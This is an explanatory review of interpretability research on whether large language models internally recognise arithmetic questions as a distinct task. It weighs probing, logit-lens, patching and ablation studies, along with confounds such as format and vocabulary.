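# Whether Large Language Models Recognise Arithmetic Questions as a Distinct Task Internally

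## What would it mean for a model to recognise a question as arithmetic?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It uses the same parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, for arithmetic, capital cities, dates and stories, with no separately written routine for each. The question is whether such a model internally marks an arithmetic question as arithmetic, and whether that mark helps produce the answer. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from models whose parameters are public and number roughly 1 to 27 billion.

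Four prompts, all built on the numbers 37 and 25, make the question concrete.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Needs computing? | Contains an operator sign? | Answer is a numeral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 37 + 25? | 62 | yes | yes | yes |
| Here are two numbers, 37 and 25. Repeat the first. | 37 | no | no | yes |
| Write 37 + 25 in words. | thirty-seven plus twenty-five | no | yes | no |
| Mira has 37 stamps and buys 25 more. How many has she now? | 62 | yes | no | yes |

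To get all four right, a model has to treat the same two numbers differently. It must add them in the sum, copy one of them in the repetition, and leave the expression unsolved when asked to spell it out. The story has no plus sign, so the model must get the addition from "buys 25 more", and it would have to subtract if Mira sold the stamps instead.

The sum and the story are arithmetic prompts because answering them correctly requires computing with numbers, however the question is worded. The repetition is number retrieval because its answer is already in the prompt. A model that recognises arithmetic has some internal state that the sum and the story both produce and the other two prompts do not. "Recognise" here does not imply awareness.

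### From the prompt to the next token

The models discussed here are transformers, which first split text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Models differ in how they split numbers. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, while the older LLaMA 7B splits numbers into digits. Experimenters usually use numbers that are one token each, so that the model predicts the whole answer in one step.

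At each token's position the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the model GPT-J). This is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the stream, the output of an attention module and the output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP both take the same incoming vector as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the MLP takes the vector after attention has added its output. The sum has the same form in both designs. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the modules so far, so researchers can ask what a single module contributed.

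Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the other positions it can read, then writes a weighted mixture of their contents. An MLP works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

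The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position only. After the final layer, an output layer turns that vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits are then converted into probabilities. In "37 + 25 =" the last position holds the equals sign, whose starting vector contains nothing about 37 or 25, so attention has to bring the numbers there. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found that attention in layers 11 to 18 of GPT-J carried information about the numbers to the last position, and MLPs around layer 20 then added information about the result. The information that distinguishes "add" from "repeat the first" must also reach the last position or change what reaches it.

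### Probes, lenses, patches and ablations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many labelled prompts, save the vector at one layer and position, fit a weighted sum of its entries to predict the label, and test it on new prompts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an influential early use of the method. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B to pick out the answer to a calculation from 1,000 candidates. The probes reached high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 on. A successful probe shows that the label can be extracted from the vector, but not that later layers use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the vector may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

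A probe can also learn the wrong property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A probe at layer 32 of 40 told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from its own dataset, with its own vocabulary and layout, and a probe for the dataset also scored 100%. This is a format confound, a surface difference between sets of prompts that coincides with the difference under study. When the researchers subtracted from the vectors whatever the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict, accuracy fell to chance. Because each dataset matched one reasoning type, the subtraction was bound to remove both, so the fall is weak evidence that the probe had detected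 only format. The experiment does show that such a design cannot separate format from reasoning, which is reason enough to distrust a probe that learned "arithmetic" from equations and "not arithmetic" from prose.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens that the vector makes most likely. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used it on GPT-NeoX-20B with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", and decoded the last position after every module. The lens shows how far a prediction has developed, but it misses information that does not resemble an output token. In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers ever appeared as the top token. No model can add reliably with only one number, so the other was presumably present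 in a form that the lens could not decode.

Activation patching tests for causes. Take "What is 37 plus 25?" and "What is 41 plus 12?". Run the model on the first prompt and store the output of one module at one position. Then run it on the second, overwrite that module's output with the stored one, and let the later layers carry on. If 62 becomes more probable and 53 less so, the module carries something that bears on the answer. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the two relative changes and called the result the indirect effect:

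IE = ½ × [ (P\*(62) − P(62)) / P(62) + (P(53) − P\*(53)) / P\*(53) ]

P is the probability without the intervention and P\* the probability with it.

The meaning of a large effect depends on how the two prompts differ. Stolfo and colleagues paired questions with different numbers but the same total, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which separated modules that carry the numbers from modules that carry the result. They also changed only the operator to trace the operation. Neither pairing can reveal a general marker for arithmetic. If one exists, both prompts switch it on, so patching replaces it with a copy of itself and changes nothing. Finding it requires patching between prompts that call for different tasks, such as the sum and the repetition.

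Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what fails. A loss of accuracy shows that the intact model depended on the component for that task. Tests on other tasks are needed to show whether the component serves only that one. A small loss is also ambiguous. Nikankin and colleagues sorted important neurons in Llama 3 8B by the numerical pattern each responds to, and zeroed one type at a time. Accuracy on calculations that fitted the pattern fell by only 29 points on average, from 95%, partly because neurons of other types still favoured the right answer. Barez and colleagues name a related difficulty, the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate for the disabled part.

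With these interventions researchers can also search for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that suffices for a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces alone, and papers compute this differently. Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over arithmetic prompts and calculated

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

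where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, and "nothing" means that averages replace every component. Their circuit reached 0.96. The choice of average matters for the present question. An average over arithmetic prompts preserves whatever all arithmetic prompts have in common, so a component whose only job was to signal "this is arithmetic" could sit outside the circuit and still have its full effect.

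### Four claims in one phrase

"The model recognises arithmetic" can mean any of four things:

1. Task type is decodable. A probe can tell from the activations whether a prompt is arithmetic.
2. Task type controls behaviour. Changing this internal information changes what the model does with the numbers.
3. Arithmetic has specialised components. Some heads or neurons matter for calculation and matter little, or not at all, for other tasks.
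4. The same representation or components serve every format, whether the sum comes in digits, number words, code or a story.

Being able to decode a task from a model's activations does not show that those activations can make the model perform it. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters a few worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms or naming capitals. After the first full example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly at every formatting token they examined: the "Q", the "A", the colons and the line break. Task identity is information of this kind, which a probe can read whether or not the model uses it. The researchers then inserted the activations into prompts that had no examples. The activation from the colon just before the answer made the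 models perform most of the tasks, so it is a task vector. Activations from the other formatting tokens mostly left accuracy near zero. The models may still use those activations, since one vector at one layer may be too little to trigger a task, and Li and colleagues did get partial transfer when they moved some activations to a different position.

A model can also use information that probes detect poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but the vectors had no influence on the answer. A failed probe therefore does not refute the claim about control. Amnesic probing tests that claim directly by removing the information a probe has found and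 checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the method to Elazar and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy need not track how much a task depends on the information.

Task information can control a model's output even if the model has no components specialised for that task. Suppose that moving one vector from the repetition prompt into "What is 37 + 25?" makes a model answer 37. The vector would be controlling the output, but the same heads might still retrieve the numbers and the same neurons write the answer in both cases, with the vector only changing how they operate. Task-vector experiments do not rule this out, because inserting a vector shows that the model can now do the task, but not which components do it.

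Specialised components may each serve a single notation. One set of neurons might handle "37 + 25 =" and another the story about stamps. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, found a similar split between representations, though they did not test components. In Gemma-2-9B, one of three models they examined, a linear classifier separated equations, in digits or spelled out, from other text with 100% accuracy at every layer above the initial embedding. The other text included questions with numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. The classifier labelled all the story problems as language, but its arithmetic examples had included no stories, so it may have learned what an equation looks like. The researchers call for causal tests. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026)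 examines neurons in three Llama 3 models, using the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems.

### Two simpler explanations

A probe could separate arithmetic prompts from all others without error even if the model registered only digits and operator signs. The model would then group "What is 37 + 25?" with "Write 37 + 25 in words" and leave out an arithmetic problem told as a story. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports almost this comparison in five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which had either to calculate an expression such as "2 \* 1 + 3" or to spell it out. The circuits for the two tasks overlapped little, while those for calculating in digits and in number words had relatively high overlap, even though the two formats share hardly any symbols. This is evidence that the models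 register more than digits and signs, at least in the parts that carry out the tasks. The evidence is not decisive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling-out circuit could also calculate reasonably well when circuit size was fixed at the top 2.5% of connections, and Kisako and colleagues caution that a few shared connections may matter out of proportion to their number.

The other simple explanation is that the model has registered only the answer type, meaning the kind of token that should come next. Such a model would group the sum with the story, as recognition requires, but it would also include "repeat the first", because all three call for a numeral. Much apparent evidence of recognition fits this explanation equally well. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues saw the probability of numerals at the last position rise sharply around layer 9, and suggested that the model starts to recognise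 there that the task is numerical. A request to copy a number might well produce the same rise.

Number retrieval is the natural control because its answers are also numerals. Stolfo and colleagues used questions of the form "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" and measured how much of the total effect of GPT-J's MLPs came from those in the later half of the network at the last position. The share was 40.2% for arithmetic and 8.7% for retrieval. The expectation of a numeral therefore does not explain what these MLPs do, but this result does not show whether it explains what a probe detects.

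### Adding without a signal for arithmetic

A model might also add correctly without a separate signal for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each of the four basic operations. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple numerical patterns, which they call heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. "226 − 68 =" activates it along with many others, and their small contributions together produce the answer 158. As a hypothetical example, 37 + 25 might activate one neuron that responds when the total lies between 60 and 70, another that responds when the numbers end in 7 and 5, and a third that responds when both are odd. Each would raise the logits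 of several numbers, but 62 is the only number whose logit all three would raise.

These neurons respond to particular numbers and operators, not to arithmetic in general, and the addition happens because the right inputs are present. A probe for arithmetic would probably still succeed, since the neurons are active on sums and presumably quiet on most other text, but it would be detecting the addition itself rather than a signal that triggered it. Such a signal would have to appear before the computation starts, and changing it would have to start or stop the computation.

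The prompt "Write 37 + 25 in words" is a difficult case for this account. It contains both numbers and the plus sign, so neurons that depend only on those should push towards 62 here too. They may do so but be outweighed by other components, in which case 62 should gain some probability in the middle of the network before losing out. Alternatively, the instruction may keep these neurons inactive, for instance by changing what attention brings to the last position, in which case information about the task does control the arithmetic. The circuit experiments on Llama 3 8B do not distinguish between these explanations, because every prompt consisted of a number, an operator, a number and an equals sign.

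The story about the stamps poses the opposite difficulty because it has no plus sign. The model must turn "buys 25 more" into an addition before its adding neurons can respond. That step could be another learned response to particular words, or it could set the same internal marker that a plus sign sets. To distinguish a marker from a collection of such responses, an experiment has to change the task while keeping the numbers, the operator sign and the answer type the same.

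## Can arithmetic prompts be told apart from other prompts by a model's activations?

Arithmetic prompts are easy to tell apart from other prompts by a model's activations. Kisako and colleagues' linear classifier separated equations from other text perfectly. It is harder to establish what the classifier had learned, because that depends on what the prompts in each group had in common. The details of the six sets of prompts therefore matter.

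| Set | Example | Number of prompts | Needs computing? | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | How do you view the nature of the world we live in? | 500 | no | language |
| Number questions | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | 200 | no | language |
| Equations | 3\*1-2=? | 100 | yes | arithmetic |
| Spelled-out equations | three times one minus two equals? | 200 | yes | arithmetic |
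| Mixed questions | {the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=? | 200 | yes | not used |
| Word problems | how much cloth a robe takes, given 2 bolts of blue and half as much white | not given | yes | not used |

The general text was split equally among English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. The number questions and the spelled-out equations were in English and Chinese. The equations used addition, subtraction and multiplication, with answers from 1 to 10. The word problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics. The researchers ran instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these prompts and saved the activation vector at the last token after each layer.

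Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of points. They trained it on four fifths of the first four sets, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every prompt had been tested once. It scored 100%, compared with the 70% it would have scored by labelling every prompt "language", since there were 700 language prompts and 300 arithmetic ones.

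The classifier could not have relied on answer type to separate equations from number questions, because both came with an instruction to answer only in numbers. It also could not have relied on digits alone, because the equations spelled out in English contain none. Every set except the general text had the instruction, which confounds the comparison between arithmetic prompts and general text but does not affect the one between equations and number questions.

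Vocabulary could still explain the classifier's 100% score. An equation, in digits or in words, consists entirely of numbers and operations, while a question about hydrogen consists of ordinary words. A classifier that had only learned to detect prompts made up of numbers and operators would score just as well. To rule this out, the language group would have needed prompts full of numbers that require no computing, such as a request to repeat the first of two numbers or to write 37 + 25 in words. The number questions are not a substitute, because the model answers them from memory rather than by retrieving a number from the prompt, and a question like the one about hydrogen contains no number.

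Kisako and colleagues also measured how far apart the sets lie, with the generalised discrimination value, or GDV:

D(A, B) = d(A) + d(B) − d(A, B)

Here d(A) and d(B) are the normalised average distances between points within each set, and d(A, B) is the average distance between a point in one set and a point in the other. A score of 0 means that the sets overlap completely, provided each within-set term is weighted by one half. A score of −1 already indicates strong separation. In Gemma-2-9B the scores were negative for most pairs and layers. General text was about as far from the spelled-out equations as from the equations in digits, which the researchers took as a sign that the kind of character does not matter. The score adds little to the classifier's result, because any consistent difference between two sets makes it negative and it does not identify the difference.

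### Why perfect separation is easy to get

A vector in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries, and the classifier trained on about 800 prompts. To fit the training labels exactly, it needs weights w and a constant b such that

w · x(i) + b = y(i) for every training prompt i,

where x(i) is the prompt's vector and y(i) is +1 or −1. That is 800 equations in 3,585 unknowns, which has a solution for almost any set of vectors and for any labels, including labels drawn at random. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore worthless as evidence. Held-out accuracy is different, because a classifier that had fitted random labels would do no better than guessing on new prompts. Kisako and colleagues reported held-out accuracy, so their 100% reflects a real difference between the groups.

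The difference may not be arithmetic. The held-out prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts and shared every surface feature of those sets, so testing on them guards against memorising individual prompts but not against learning a surface rule that every equation satisfies. They were also not fully new, because the spelled-out set restates the equations from the digit set, and a random split leaves another version of most held-out equations in the training data.

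A classifier also reached 100% in the study's other comparisons, separating equations in digits from the same equations in words, and general text from number questions. Since two ways of writing the same sum are as separable as a sum and a question about hydrogen, separability cannot show that the model treats arithmetic as a distinct task.

Other kinds of prompt give similar results. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports a test on 14 models using five categories of system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's question. A classifier had to identify the category from how the instructions changed the model's vectors. Its accuracy exceeded 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance. It could identify the category even where the instructions barely changed the overall arrangement of the vectors. Over the same layers, the similarity between the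 arrangements with and without the instructions ranged from 0.88 to 1.0, where 1 means no change.

A probe for task identity can fail, at least in small models trained on very similar tasks. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes two-layer models trained on two tasks, copy-first and copy-last. A probe could strongly distinguish the tasks only in the later layers of models whose training had favoured one task over the other. After balanced training, the tasks were much harder to tell apart. It is much less surprising that a probe succeeds in a large model on prompts with different vocabularies.

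### The word problems that counted as language

Kisako and colleagues then tested the trained classifier on two sets it had not seen, the word problems and the mixed questions. It labelled every question in both sets as language at every layer. The model's inability to solve the questions does not explain this, because it answered about 55% of the mixed questions correctly and the classifier labelled those as language too.

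The mixed questions end exactly as an equation does, with a minus sign, a digit, an equals sign and a question mark, so detecting an operator cannot explain the classifier's results on its own. A rule based on the vocabulary of the whole prompt fits better, since the mixed questions and the word problems both contain many ordinary words. This explanation also fits the finding that general text with its word order shuffled still lay close to the original text and far from the equations, which shows that the separation does not depend on sentence structure.

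Because word problems formed their own cluster, apart from both language and equations, Kisako and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that models have a separate arithmetic region for each task format and no universal one. The data are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. A support vector machine gives the most weight to the directions in which the training groups differ most, and equations differ from prose in many ways. If equations and stories shared a component meaning "compute something", but it was small compared with the difference between symbols and prose, the classifier would give it little weight and would label a story as language however strongly the component was present. To find such a component, researchers would have to train the classifier on stories that need computing and stories that do not, so that prose no longer predicted the label.

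### What the embedding layer can show

The classifier scored 100% at every layer except the embedding layer, which holds each token's starting vector. Kisako and colleagues argued from this exception that a difference in tokens alone could not explain the result.

The argument fails because most of the prompts end with the same question mark. A token's starting vector depends only on the token itself, so the last position has the same vector for the equation and for the question about hydrogen. No classifier can separate identical inputs, so failure was certain for those prompts, whatever the model does later. The failure shows only that the final token is not itself the cue.

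One layer later the position no longer holds only a question mark. Leaving aside normalisation, an attention head in the first layer adds

a(1)·V·e(1) + a(2)·V·e(2) + … + a(n)·V·e(n)

to the vector at the last position. Here e(j) is the starting vector of the j-th token, a(j) is the weight that the head gives it, and V is a fixed matrix. This is a weighted average of the prompt's words. An average over "three", "times", "one" and "minus" differs from an average over "what", "atomic" and "hydrogen", and a linear classifier can pick up the difference. If the classifier relied on vocabulary alone, it should fail at the embedding and succeed from the first layer on, which is what happened. A model that worked out what the prompt required would more plausibly need several layers. A simple check would be to train the same classifier on the plain average of each prompt's starting vectors. If that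 also scored 100%, the model's layers would have added nothing to the result.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) provides direct evidence that surface details reach the last position. It used 77 word problems, each in a set of ten copies that differed only in a single digit, so any difference between a set's vectors at the last token must come from that digit. After each set's average was subtracted, a probe identified the digit in problems it had never seen with an average accuracy of 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.88 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.10 for guessing. In Ouro-1.4B, which runs the same layers several times, a probe of this kind also read a colour word from an irrelevant added sentence with an accuracy of 0.99 or more.

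An ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time, read the same digit far less accurately, scoring 0.13 to 0.27 in Qwen2.5-7B and never above 0.52, even with 45,000 training questions. A surface detail can therefore be present at the last position but hard to read when the surrounding text varies. On bare additions, which differ only in their numbers, the same kind of probe read both numbers with an accuracy of at least 0.96. The equations of Kisako and colleagues are much closer to these additions than to varied word problems. Whether a prompt consists of numbers at all should also be easier to read than the value of one digit, because it is a far coarser property.

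### When the dataset and the label coincide

In the experiment described earlier on three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, Sahoo and colleagues set out to show how a format confound can make a probe perfectly accurate. Their deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, their inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and their abductive ones from αNLI. Questions in αNLI have two answer options, while those in the other two benchmarks have four. The probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when the researchers left αNLI out, so it did not need the difference in the number of options. The remaining cue could have been vocabulary, subject matter or the type of reasoning.

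Sahoo and colleagues subtracted from the activations whatever the dataset and the format could predict. The probe's accuracy then fell to chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. But this fall was inevitable, because each dataset supplied a single type of reasoning. A regression that includes the dataset's name predicts roughly the average vector of each dataset, so subtracting the prediction leaves all three datasets with the same average and gives a logistic-regression probe nothing to learn from. If every LogiQA question shared a fixed "deductive" component, the subtraction would remove it along with the effects of vocabulary. The researchers concede that including the dataset's name may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only what the number of options and the response length predict.

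Removing a nuisance variable's linear effect from the activations works better when that variable and the label can vary separately. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the label is whether a model's first attempt at a programming task passes its tests, for 444 tasks from one benchmark. Prompt length predicts success better than chance, so the study removes from each entry of the hidden vector whatever length can linearly predict. Prompts of the same length still differ in whether the model succeeds, so the remaining activations can still contain information about success for the probe to detect.

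A steering experiment was supposed to settle the causal side. Sahoo and colleagues computed the direction from the average vector of one reasoning type to that of another, added it to the model's activations at layer 32 while the model wrote its answer, and counted how many previously wrong answers became right. The figure was 40.0%, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well:

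p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The test had little statistical power. It used at most 15 questions, so the 8.3-point gap amounts to roughly one question. Even if the chosen direction had beaten all 20 random ones, p could not have fallen below 1/21, or about 0.048. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the hypothesis, since a model could switch its type of reasoning and still get the answer wrong. The experiment does not support the idea that the separation matters for behaviour, but it is only weak evidence against it.

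None of these questions tested arithmetic as a task, and the conclusion may not apply to it. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The reasoning matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, little better than the 33.3% expected by chance, so the model may treat the three benchmarks as one task. It cannot do the same with adding 37 to 25 and repeating 37, because the outputs differ. However, the study by Kisako and colleagues has the same design flaw. It also drew each label from its own sets of prompts, and within those sets no statistical correction can separate "needs computing" from "looks like an equation".

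### Control tasks and selectivity

A different worry about probes is that they may be powerful enough to learn a task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an earlier language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context, and trained probes to name each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. No language model has any reason to represent these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising the tag of each. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

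selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

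Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in the first layer because it is easier to read there. If the same holds in current models, surface vocabulary could most easily produce perfect separation in the first few layers.

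A weakness of selectivity is that it ignores the representation's effect on the control score and assumes that the score depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random part-of-speech labels dropped substantially when the trained model's parameters were replaced with random ones. A difference in selectivity between two models or layers may therefore come from how easily each lets a probe identify words.

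The original recipe is almost uninformative for whole prompts. A probe can memorise a random tag for "cat" and apply it when the word recurs in a new sentence, but each equation in a test set is new. If researchers gave every prompt its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen prompts, so the control score would be at chance and selectivity would be high by default. It would be just as high for a probe that had learned only to spot equations. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That inference is reasonable when the concern is memorisation, but it fails when format is confounded with the target property, because the representation does encode the format.

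A more useful control would assign labels at random to whole prompt sets. For example, of the four training sets used by Kisako and colleagues, general text and equations could form class A, and number questions and spelled-out equations class B. A model would have no need to represent this arbitrary grouping. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, however, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two of four tight clusters from the other two, so a linear classifier would probably score close to 100% on this control as well. The arithmetic classifier's selectivity would then be close to zero.

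Recent work has begun to use controls that target a specific shortcut in this way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will restore the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by inferring a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable cue. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An equivalent control for arithmetic would shuffle the labels among prompts of the same format. That is possible only if each format contains both prompts that need computing and prompts that do not,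 as in the crossed design discussed later.

### Training on one kind of prompt and testing on another

A probe that has learned a surface cue should fail when the cue changes. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) applied this test in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, to a distinction close to that between arithmetic and other prompts. They labelled user queries by whether a lookup was enough to answer them or they needed processing. The processing category is broader than arithmetic because it also includes comparing several items and making a conditional choice.

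Half of the 1,600 training queries came largely from benchmarks with the usual confound, with trivia questions as lookups and GSM8K problems as processing. The other half came in families of eight queries about one scenario, such as a calendar or a bank account. Each family contained both lookups and processing queries, so the topic could not reveal the label. The 920 test queries included 400 from five domains reserved for testing and 200 from or modelled on other benchmarks. Across all 920, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B distinguished lookups from processing with 97.28% accuracy.

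The probe had evidently learned more than the style of one benchmark. But a probe on the first layer's output already classified 92.5% of the 160 validation queries correctly, and one layer can probably offer little more than a mixture of the words in the query. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote queries whose wording suggests the wrong category. In one, they state that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and ask how many it lists. This query tests a separate distinction, between supplied and external information. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the query, so the task is number retrieval.

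On the 70 misleading queries aimed at the distinction between lookup and processing, the probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 67.14% (47 correct). Two classifiers that used only word and letter counts each scored 44.29% (31 correct), and one based on E5, a general-purpose text encoder, scored 55.71% (39 correct). The probe's fall shows that much of its original accuracy depended on wording that wasn't misleading. Its lead over the text-only classifiers suggests that the model's activations also contain less superficial information. But the probe beat E5 by only eight queries, and a language model may simply register subtler features of wording than a text encoder does. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information.

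Studies that stay within arithmetic find that probes transfer well, but only to inputs similar to those they were trained on. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small probes on bare three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B to predict whether the model was about to make a mistake. With no further training, the probes detected errors in the model's solutions to GSM8K word problems with about 85% accuracy. The word problems were new to the probes, but the sums were familiar in form, because the researchers had told the model to write each step as an equation in digits and they read the activations at the equals sign, as in training.

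*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) trained a probe on Llama-3-8B's activations to tell apart sums with the larger number first, sums with the smaller number first, and sums of a number with itself. Trained on two-digit numbers, the probe reached nearly 100% accuracy on four-digit numbers by layer 14. Another probe, trained on additions to read the hundreds digit of the result, read that digit with over 80% accuracy at its best layer for multiplications, and with 60 to 70% for subtractions. All of these prompts were written in symbols. The probes also read properties of a calculation, so they cannot show whether the model distinguishes calculations from other prompts.

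*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports probes that estimate the size of a number from the activations of Mistral-7B. A linear probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation in each, but probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other. A probe trained on a mixture can combine separate cues for each notation into one set of weights, so its success does not show that the two notations share a representation. Kisako and colleagues also trained their main classifier on a mixture, with equations in digits and in words pooled under one label, so its perfect score on both could come from two unrelated cues. Training on the digits alone and testing on the words would have been more informative, and they already had the prompts to do so.

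Only one experiment described here, the test on word problems and mixed questions, checked whether a probe trained to separate arithmetic from other prompts also works on arithmetic written in a new way. The probe failed completely on the new form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* studies a related question with probes that read the answer to a calculation at the last token. In Llama-3-8B, these probes reached 93.3% on word problems that the model had answered correctly, but each format had its own probe, so the result does not show that a probe for one format works on another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) studies circuits in 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. Researchers could use these prompts to train a probe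 on digits and test it on words if they added matching prompts in each format that contain the same numbers but need no calculation.

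## How early in the network does a model treat a prompt as arithmetic?

Kisako and colleagues' classifier cannot show when a model starts to treat a prompt as arithmetic, because vocabulary alone could explain the classifier's success from the first layer on. Researchers have therefore tried decoding the model's provisional predictions layer by layer, and removing information from the early layers to measure how many layers the model can go without it.

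Baeumel and colleagues took the first approach in a November 2025 workshop paper. They make the most explicit claim about timing, that models recognise an arithmetic task in early layers and generate the correct result only late in the network.

### Numerals early, answers late

The main model studied was GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. It received four sets of 500 prompts, two of additions and two of subtractions. One set of each kind used numbers up to 99 and the other used numbers up to 520, so every number was a single token. The model solved 97% of the small additions and 79% of the large ones.

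On large additions, the logit lens showed the probability of numerals at the last position rising sharply from around layer 9. These numerals bore little relation to the answer, and a numeral became the most likely token after an MLP only in the last layer. The plus sign appeared just after attention in layer 37, with an average probability of 0.99. The correct answer rose in the ranking around layers 35 to 40. On small additions, it appeared as early as layer 26 and ranked first from around layers 32 to 34. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may solve easy and hard sums by different mechanisms. However, their curves average over all prompts, including the 21% of large additions that the model got wrong, which could explain part of the delay.

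The case for early recognition rests on the rise at layer 9. Baeumel and colleagues present early recognition as a finding in their abstract, but in their results they write only that the rise "could indicate" it. Apart from the answer type, another simple explanation is that the lens may have picked up the numbers in the prompt as they moved to the last position. Just after attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, numerals held 87 to 99% of the probability, and the researchers conjecture that these peaks are traces of the two numbers arriving.

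A number-retrieval control, such as "Please copy the first number: 306 + 136 =", would have tested both explanations, but the study had none.

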